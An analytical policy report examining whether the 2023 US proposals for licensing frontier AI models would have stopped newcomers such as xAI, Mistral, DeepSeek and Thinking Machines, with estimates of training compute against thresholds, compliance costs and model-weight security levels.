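# Which frontier AI entrants of 2023 to 2025 a licensing regime would have stopped

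## What did the 2023 proposals require, and who has entered since?

An AI license would be a government permit that a company needs before it trains or releases a very capable AI model. The idea comes from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and drug manufacturing, where governments require permission in advance because a remedy after an accident comes too late. It gained prominence in the United States between May and September 2023, when the chief executive of OpenAI, a group of two dozen researchers, two senators and the president of Microsoft all argued for some version of it. Congress enacted none of these proposals. Meanwhile, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and several other companies began to train their own large models without needing a license. Critics had feared that licensing would protect the companies already at the top, and that fear can now be checked against each newcomer.

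A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In 2023 the standard example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer runs over text and other data to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict a finished model's capabilities. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies. In this report, the incumbents are the companies that already trained frontier models by mid-2023: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. An entrant is a company founded in 2023 to 2025 that trains frontier models or has raised money to do so.

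A government can require a license at different stages of building and releasing a model. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, identifies three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it, meaning releasing it to users. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would apply for a development license before training a model in them and a deployment license before offering the model to customers. A legislature could instead require only the deployment license and make it conditional on how the developer trained the model. A company could then begin training without permission, but it would have to follow the rules from the start of training or risk having a model it could not sell.

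### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham said that building a nuclear power plant requires a license and asked whether Altman's tools should require one too. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for that. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The government would set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

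Altman later told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a license, but that he preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for more powerful future models, not for what existing models could do.

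Altman said several times that the law should not hold up small companies, open-source projects or individual researchers. He wanted the pressure to fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned that regulation could impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't." The licensing requirement he proposed depended on how capable a model was, so a startup would have been exempt only while its models stayed below the threshold. A new company that merely matched GPT-4 would presumably not have needed a license, but one that went on to build the more powerful models Altman had in mind would have needed one, just as OpenAI would. His written evidence, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, is milder because he asked there for "licensing or registration requirements" covering both development and release, and a duty to register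 is a much lower hurdle than a license.

The other witnesses at the hearing disagreed about how to regulate AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, in which the developer has to show that benefits outweigh harms. He also warned of rules that do little for safety and create so much work that only big companies can comply. IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI. On licenses, she would go no further than "some of them potentially, yes."

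*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) followed in July with the fullest account of how a regime might work. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It describes three approaches to enforcement, in order of strictness: voluntary certification, a regulator with power to fine, and licensing. The authors thought licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and conceded that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive.

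They compared a deployment license to the rules for drugs, which companies may sell only after proper testing. They compared a development license to the rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before a test flight, and for dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the American government and submit to inspections. They wanted control before release because thieves can take a model while it is still in the laboratory, companies use their models internally and try them on test users long before launch, and some models may never go on general sale.

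Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for incumbents, acknowledged in their 2023 proposal that licensing could harm newcomers. They wrote that the conditions of a development license must not be "overly burdensome for new entrants," and suggested that the government subsidize compliance for smaller organizations. They listed the concentration of power in the licensed companies as a possible side effect, and observed that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has plenty of expertise.

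In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

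The senators did not specify when a company would need its license. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the plan as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to license holders. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, likewise described a license that companies would need when developing such models. The framework's wording fits a development license better than any other reading.

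Altman, and Anderljung and colleagues, wanted to license the models that would come after GPT-4. Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 itself as an example of a model that would need a license, and they included neither a compute threshold nor an exemption for small companies. Taken literally, their framework would cover any company that matched GPT-4, even one that did so years later, at low cost, when the leading models were more capable.

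Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed the framework before the same subcommittee on September 12 in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*. He wanted to limit licensing to a small class of highly capable models. He agreed with the senators that developers should test such models before release, and thought the testing might have to be extensive and involve both internal and outside experts. Smith suggested that a license might also require advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments focused on dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and checkpoints along the way. He also wanted governments to recognize each other's approvals. He said the effect on open-source models was one of the details that needed more thought.

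Brad Smith also proposed a license for data centers. Their operators would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and safety engineering, and would have to know who their customers are. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed facilities. Microsoft sold cloud computing and was OpenAI's main partner, so it stood to gain from this rule. The rule would be convenient for an entrant that rents its computers, since the cloud provider would do much of the security work, but an entrant that builds its own data center, as xAI did in Memphis in 2024, would have needed a second license.

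The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, drafted a full statute and offered it to congressional offices in April 2024. The provisions listed in the group's *Release* (2024) go well beyond the framework. They would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, require permits, monitor AI hardware, impose civil and criminal liability, protect whistleblowers, and give the administration emergency powers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB* and found four levels of concern. Low-concern systems face no restrictions, and developers of medium-concern systems must check them every month for gains in capability. High-concern systems need permits, and very-high-concern systems need further countermeasures. The bill also includes a fast track for suitable uses. A small company with a modest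 model would therefore have had little contact with the permit office, which is close to what Altman had described to the Senate.

None of this became law. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, but the framework remained a proposal. In 2026, American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that Congress had still passed no comprehensive law on AI development. The worry about newcomers continued in 2024, when the sponsors of a Senate bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), wrote into it that requirements on industry should not bar new entrants. Altman had changed his emphasis by May 2025, when he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us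 down," according to Fortune (2025), which contrasted this with his testimony of two years earlier.

### What a licensed developer would have had to do

The senators left the content of the safety standards to the future regulator, so the best guide to what an applicant would have faced is Anderljung and colleagues' list. It has four core standards. Security against theft appears separately, as a possible condition of a development license.

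- Assess the risks. The developer tests the model during and immediately after training for dangerous capabilities, and also for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its developer and users intend.
- Let outsiders examine the model. Auditors and red-teamers (experts who try to make a model misbehave) need enough skill, time, money and access to do the job properly, and their findings go to the public or to a regulator.
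- Tie release to assessed risk. A model with no severe risks can go out freely. If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer watches the model closely for a period such as twelve months. If some uses are dangerous, the developer adds safeguards, for example identity checks on customers. A model with severe risks that no safeguard reliably contains stays unreleased.
- Keep watching after release. The developer repeats a lighter version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and changes the safeguards when new information warrants it.
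- Protect the model from theft, both before and after release.

A well-run company could have done most of this in 2023. According to Altman, OpenAI had already spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its release, with help from outside experts. Two items would have been harder for particular entrants. As part of monitoring, Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not open-sourcing it until that seems safe enough. A company that releases open weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run, cannot take them back. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released models this way. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest, for later and more dangerous models, a rule against large jumps in capability, which a regulator could define as a multiple of the computing power behind the largest model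 already known to be safe. That rule would restrain the leading developer but hardly affect a newcomer still catching up.

### Standards, discretion and proof of safety

Licensing laws can treat newcomers very differently. Under a standards-based license, the government publishes its safety standards and grants a permit to every applicant that meets them, with no cap on the number of holders, as it does with driving licenses. Under a discretionary license, officials may refuse applicants without a published test, so applicants cannot know in advance what would satisfy them. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, describes the Trump administration's recent practice of holding back frontier models on "unspecified criteria," which resembles discretionary licensing.

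The 2023 proposals lean toward published standards. Altman spoke of stated safety thresholds, and Anderljung and colleagues would grant a deployment license to a developer that demonstrates compliance with specified standards. The Center for AI Policy's draft falls between published standards and official discretion, because officials would weigh each permit as a whole against a set of rubrics, and thezvi complained that much of this needed better specification. In 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues admit, nobody had a complete set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so a regulator that began work in 2024 would have had to rely on judgment for a while, whatever kind of license the statute specified.

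A process standard requires a company to carry out set steps, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and admitting outside auditors. An outcome standard requires the company to show that the model itself is acceptably safe. The four programs in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework are process standards, as are most of the items on the list above. Outcome standards include Altman's tests that a model must pass, Marcus's demand for proof that benefits outweigh harms, and the rule that keeps a model with uncontained severe risks off the market.

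An entrant can meet a process standard by hiring people and spending money, but it may fail an outcome standard however much it spends, because the methods for making models safe are incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues call reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem. Gregory Smith would make deployment licenses depend on showing that a model behaves safely, but he grants in the same article that the science of evaluating models is in its infancy. A strict outcome standard might have stopped OpenAI and Google along with everyone else. In that case it would have been close to a moratorium, and incumbents' advantage would have been the models they had already released, if the law let them keep selling those.

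### The companies that entered

The seven companies below are the main cases. They differ in country and progress, and three had not released a large general-purpose model of their own by the end of 2025.

| Company | Founded | Country | Founders' previous employers | First model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | United States | Elon Musk: Tesla, SpaceX, co-founder of OpenAI; others from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft | Grok-1, November 2023 |
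| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | China | Yang Zhilin: the startup Recurrent AI, earlier research at Google and Meta | Model behind the Kimi chatbot, October 2023 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | France | Google DeepMind and Meta | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | China | Liang Wenfeng: the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | United States | Google DeepMind | None by the end of 2025; a coding agent, Asimov, in July 2025 |
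| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | United States and Israel | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy: OpenAI; Daniel Gross: Apple | None by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | United States | Mira Murati and others: OpenAI | None by the end of 2025; Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' models, in October 2025 |

xAI, Moonshot, Mistral and DeepSeek all existed before Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, and each had released a model before the end of 2023, the date by which Blumenthal hoped to have a bill. No realistic American license could have prevented their founding or their first release. By the time one took effect, they would have been working on their second or third generation of models. Reflection, SSI and Thinking Machines were founded later and could have been required to get a license from the start.

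Whether a license covers development or deployment also matters for these three. SSI said at its founding that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so a deployment license would not have applied to it for years, but a development license could have applied to its first large training run.

Whether a license would have stopped a given entrant depends on five tests:

1. Coverage: would the rule have applied to the company's models at all?
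2. Money: could the company have paid for the testing, audits and security?
3. Safety practice: would it have met the standards, judging by what it actually did?
4. Jurisdiction: would an American license have reached a company in Paris, Hangzhou or Beijing?
5. Delay: could the wait for a decision, or doubt about the result, have sunk a company that was able to pay and comply?

A company doesn't need a license if its models fall below the threshold or outside the reach of American law, and the other tests then hardly matter. A company that does need one must be able to afford it, meet the safety requirements and withstand the wait for a decision. Failing any one of these three tests is enough to stop it. The 2023 proposals offer little help with the last test, because neither Blumenthal and Hawley nor Brad Smith gave the regulator a deadline for its decisions.

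"Stopped" also needs a strict meaning, because almost any license would have delayed an entrant by some weeks and cost it some money. A license stops a company if it keeps the company from ever training a frontier model or from ever releasing one. A company that ships the same model three months late has lost something, possibly a lot in a fast market, but it has still entered. A license could also close the American market to a foreign company while leaving it free to train and sell everywhere else.

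## Which entrants' models would have needed a license?

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 150 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, released seven months earlier. The two companies were much closer in ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes both xAI's Grok-3 and DeepSeek's R1, which was built from V3, among its examples of frontier models as of March 2025. Whether an entrant would need a license therefore depends heavily on what the law measures and where it sets the threshold.

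### Three possible lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Secretary of Commerce could revise. A company training a general-purpose model above that threshold, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to train the model. If Congress had wanted a license in 2024, it would probably have started from this threshold, since the government had already adopted it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

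The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its total training compute exceeded that amount, and the developer of such a model has extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

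The framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley uses GPT-4 as its example and sets no numerical threshold. This implies that any general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-4 would need a license.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The European line is about half that amount, and the American line, 10^26 FLOP, is about five times as much. A license requirement at the American line would have exempted GPT-4, roughly as Altman wanted. The European line covers it, as the senators' framework would have.

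### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For every token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction and then works backward to find out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. This gives the standard estimate:

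training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) recommends this formula in its guidelines for developers, but states it for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Most of the entrants' recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should include only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token.

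DeepSeek (2024) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using the total parameter count instead would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold, but most of that computation never took place. A licensing statute that used this formula would have to specify which parameter count to use.

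The European Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. Using the figures from the Commission's H100 example (989 trillion operations per second at 50 percent utilization), this comes to about 5 × 10^24 operations. The estimate from parameters and tokens is better, because the utilization here is a guess and DeepSeek did part of the work in a low-precision format that runs faster.

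Thinking Machines released its first large model in July 2026. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just above the European threshold. Later training stages would raise the total slightly.

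DeepSeek's newest models fall below the European line. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about 3 percent under the line. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

xAI and Mistral have published less about their models, so Epoch works from indirect evidence and grades each estimate as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. For Grok-2 and Grok-3 it used training time, hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. For Mistral Large it took the known cost of the training and divided by what a cloud provider, Scaleway, charged for chips. The figure for Mistral Large 2 combines what is known about its predecessor, details of the training cluster and the model's benchmark scores.

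| Company | Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2 | 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Epoch, high-precision | Yes | No |
| xAI | Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch, high-precision | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch, with significant uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch, low-precision | Barely | No |
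| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch, low-precision | Probably | No |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Formula | No | No |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Formula | No | No |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Formula | Just under | No |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Formula | Barely | No |
| OpenAI, for comparison | GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch, low-precision | Yes | No |

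Estimates of compute from benchmark scores are rough. Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for Mistral Large 2 were too high by that factor, its true compute would be 9.5 × 10^24, just below the European threshold.

The Grok 4 figure has a different weakness. Epoch AI extrapolated its estimate of 246 million H100 hours from Grok-3, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At 50 percent utilization, those hours would yield about 4.4 × 10^26 operations, so the hours and the compute figure are at least consistent. An error would have to be very large to matter here, because the estimates for both Grok-3 and Grok 4 are more than four times the American threshold.

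### Who would have been above each line

Of xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, SSI and Thinking Machines, only xAI had released a model above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection had no large model yet, but could have needed a development license if they had planned a training run above that threshold, as Biden's order applied to planned models as well as finished ones.

For most of this period, a licensing threshold of 10^26 would have applied to no one. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data above that level was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, sixteen months after Biden's order and a few weeks after Trump revoked it. Epoch estimates only 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, but that estimate is imprecise and the model may have been above the threshold. If Epoch's estimates are right, xAI, a two-year-old entrant, would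 have been the first company to need a license, before OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably adds Mistral. Mistral Large is so close to the threshold that a 10 percent error in the assumed chip price could put it on the other side, so the evidence for including Mistral is mainly Mistral Large 2. In 2026, the same threshold adds Thinking Machines.

DeepSeek-V3 falls below both compute thresholds, and R1 almost certainly does too. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the V3 base model, according to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), so R1's total compute is V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used in that further training. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the further training would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3 did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that V3.1 and V3.2 kept the original V3 design.

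Moonshot's models are harder to classify. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, includes none from Moonshot. Epoch searched Chinese leaderboards for candidates, but it also names 22 further models that it could not rule out. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from 2026, has 1.1 trillion total parameters, but training compute depends on the number of active parameters. A model trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 51 billion active parameters to pass the European threshold.

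Compute is only loosely related to a company's standing. The list includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, at 1.1 × 10^25, so a European-style license would have applied to Aramco but not to the Chinese company whose models were competing with OpenAI's.

A company just over a threshold could also have avoided it by training a little less. Thinking Machines could have stayed under 10^25 by training Inkling on 40 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion, which would probably have made the model only slightly worse. xAI, by contrast, would have had to cut Grok-3's training compute by almost 80 percent to get under 10^26. The Commission's rules also allow a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30 percent, and Mistral Large, Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are all within that margin of the European threshold, so people could honestly disagree about which side they fall on. Companies this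 close could partly have chosen whether to need a license, so the requirement would have been unlikely to keep them out of the field.

A license for data centers, of the kind Brad Smith proposed, would also have covered xAI but not DeepSeek. Biden's order required reports on any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed the Commission assumes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was thought to be the only single site large enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would need at least 200,000 chips.

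### A capability line

If a license had been required for any model equal to GPT-4, DeepSeek would have needed one. DeepSeek reports that V3 performs comparably to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to GPT-4o, a stronger successor to GPT-4. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reaches the same judgment and rates R1's reasoning as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. Judging by compute, xAI would have needed a license from Grok-2 at the latest. Mistral Large 2 would probably have required one too, because Epoch estimates that it used as much compute as GPT-4, and by 2024 developers had learned to get more out of the same compute. Thinking Machines would have needed one for Inkling, which scored level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a blind comparison of web apps built by the models.

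The drawback of a capability line is that a developer can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. A regulator could easily use such a line for a deployment license, but for a development license it would have to rely on forecasts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that such forecasts looked feasible because researchers had found "scaling laws", which use the amount of compute and data to predict a model's average error at guessing text. That error predicts practical abilities less reliably, and models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted.

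Forecasts of a model's performance from its training compute would have been least accurate for entrants like DeepSeek. When Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the scores of DeepSeek-V2, the model before V3, suggested 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the true figure of 1.0 × 10^24. An official who judged DeepSeek's next training run by its size would therefore have expected a much weaker model than DeepSeek produced.

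The regulator could instead have required tests during training. DeepSeek needed 3.7 days for every trillion tokens and finished the main training of V3 in less than two months. If the law had required a license from the moment a model matched GPT-4, DeepSeek would have reached that point partway through the run and would have had to stop and apply or continue without a license. It would have been sensible for DeepSeek, and every other developer with a chance of matching GPT-4, to apply before starting. A capability threshold would therefore have affected many more developers than those whose models reached it.

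The phrase "equal to GPT-4" is also unclear, because models have uneven strengths. DeepSeek-V3 was behind GPT-4o on factual questions in English but ahead of it on those in Chinese. It led in programming contests but did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering. A published standard would need a fixed set of tests and a pass mark for each. Without them, officials would decide case by case, and the license would start to look discretionary even if Congress had meant it to be standards-based.

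The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to designate individual models, to get the advantages of both. A licensing regime with the same structure could have set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and let officials add R1 once its abilities were known. Caputo doubts that the power to designate will matter as much as the law's text suggests. Regulators cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so he expects the threshold to be the cutoff in practice.

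### Why compute has become a weaker measure

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Compute thresholds depend on that practice. Two techniques have since made the thresholds less effective, and DeepSeek used both.

The first is reasoning training. A developer gives a finished base model problems in areas such as mathematics or programming and rewards correct answers, and the model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. Transformer reports that for a time this gave improvements comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but according to Transformer, evaluators did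 not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A license based on compute would have burdened xAI most when its extra compute was giving it no clear lead.

Part of a reasoning model's ability also comes from computing done after training, each time the model answers a question. Users of DeepSeek's V4 models can choose how much effort the model spends. V4-Flash took about an eighth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, but DeepSeek reports that at maximum effort it matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning. Changing the effort setting changes the model's ability but not its training compute, so it cannot move the model above or below a training-compute threshold.

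Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. DeepSeek used an early R1 model as the teacher in the final stage of V3's training, which noticeably improved V3's reasoning.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the teacher or to generate synthetic data that is already public. Generating private data adds little to the total because it requires only the forward pass, at about two operations per active parameter per token. A teacher the size of V3 could generate a trillion tokens with roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2 percent of the compute used to train V3.

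This exemption could determine whether DeepSeek-V4 crosses the European line. After pretraining, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled their skills into a single model. V4-Pro is only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short of the line, and the specialists' training could easily have exceeded that. On a plain reading of the guidelines, DeepSeek may leave this training out because the specialists served as teachers in a distillation. The final distillation run does count, however, and might be enough by itself to put V4-Pro over the line. The Commission's general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities also supports including the specialists' training. A licensing authority would have had to settle such questions before it could tell DeepSeek whether to apply.

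The guidelines also let a developer leave out the compute it used for research experiments, even if those experiments taught it how to train more efficiently. This is reasonable, since nobody could say which model the experiments belong to, but a company with good ideas can then build a strong model with little counted compute. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours likewise leaves out its earlier research.

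Compute is still useful for identifying the companies with the largest training runs, though it no longer identifies the most capable models. Caputo complained in early 2025 that the European threshold would miss reasoning models unless regulators interpreted "cumulative" compute quite broadly, but the Commission's guidelines that July included reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in the total. Reasoning training has also come to use more compute. Epoch's researchers thought in 2025 that this compute could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, and they expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

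Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to plan for changing both the numbers and the measure itself. The European experience suggests that such changes would be contested, partly because of the entrants. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, even though tens of models were about to pass it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, both Mistral Large models and Inkling would fall below it, and Grok-3 and Grok 4 would be the only entrants' models in the table still above it.

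## Could the entrants have afforded to comply?

A company that crosses a compute threshold has already paid for a great deal of computing. By the European Commission's figures, an H100 chip performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour in practice. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes 5.6 million chip-hours, which cost about $11 million at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of V3. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million. These estimates are low because they leave out failed runs, experiments and salaries, and because chip rents were often twice as high in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training a model on GPT-4's scale at tens of millions of dollars, and that of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions.

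If compliance had cost $10 million a year, it would have cost nearly as much as the chips for a single training run just above the European threshold, but only 9 percent as much as the chips for a run at the American threshold. Whether an entrant could have paid depends on the actual cost of compliance and how much money the company had left after buying its computing.

### Testing, audits and staff

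No company has applied for a license of the kind proposed in 2023, so nobody knows what one would have cost. The closest evidence comes from other AI laws and organizations that test models.

The paperwork looks cheap. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company selling high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. In 2025 Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, had several chatbots estimate the work that New York's RAISE Act, then a bill on safety plans for frontier developers, would create. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. Chatbots are a weak source for this estimate, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost a few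 million dollars.

Testing for dangerous capabilities costs more, mainly because it needs scarce experts. Automated tests are cheap to run. A Princeton-led team reported in 2025 that more than 21,000 test runs of AI agents, across nine models, had cost about $40,000. Designing a test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen is much harder, and may require biologists, a laboratory and human volunteers.

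The budgets of whole testing organizations give a rough upper limit on the cost of testing one developer's models. METR, a nonprofit that has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for their ability to act autonomously, obtained about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. The British government started its own testing body in 2023 with £100 million. Each organization examines models from several developers, so one developer's share should cost much less than the total. METR has not charged companies for its evaluations, but a licensing regime with dozens of applicants could hardly have relied on charity.

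For a worked example, assume that a license would have cost each company $10 million a year. All four parts of this budget are assumed figures:

- $3 million for ten compliance and safety staff, at $300,000 each including overheads
- $2 million for dangerous-capability tests, with a lighter repeat every few months
- $1 million for outside auditors and red-teamers
- $4 million for security against criminals and dishonest employees

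The total is far above the estimates for paperwork and well below the budget of a national testing institute. It would rise with the number of models, since each major release needs a new assessment. This would have added more to xAI's costs than to most companies'. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its stock market listing, reports four major versions of Grok since November 2023. A company that releases one model every two years could spread its testing costs over a longer period.

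### Security against theft

Security is the item most likely to exceed the assumed budget. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can stop | Typical resources of such an attacker |
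|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

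SL5 assumes an attacker with a thousand times the budget that SL3 does, and it requires different kinds of defenses. To reach SL3, a company limits how many copies of the weights exist and how many employees can access them, hardens the software those employees use for access, and runs a program against insider threats. This takes good engineers and causes some inconvenience. To reach SL5, the company also has to isolate the machines that hold the weights from outside networks, guard the buildings, and check the hardware for tampering in the supply chain. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist in 2024. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching SL5 would take years and need help from national security agencies.

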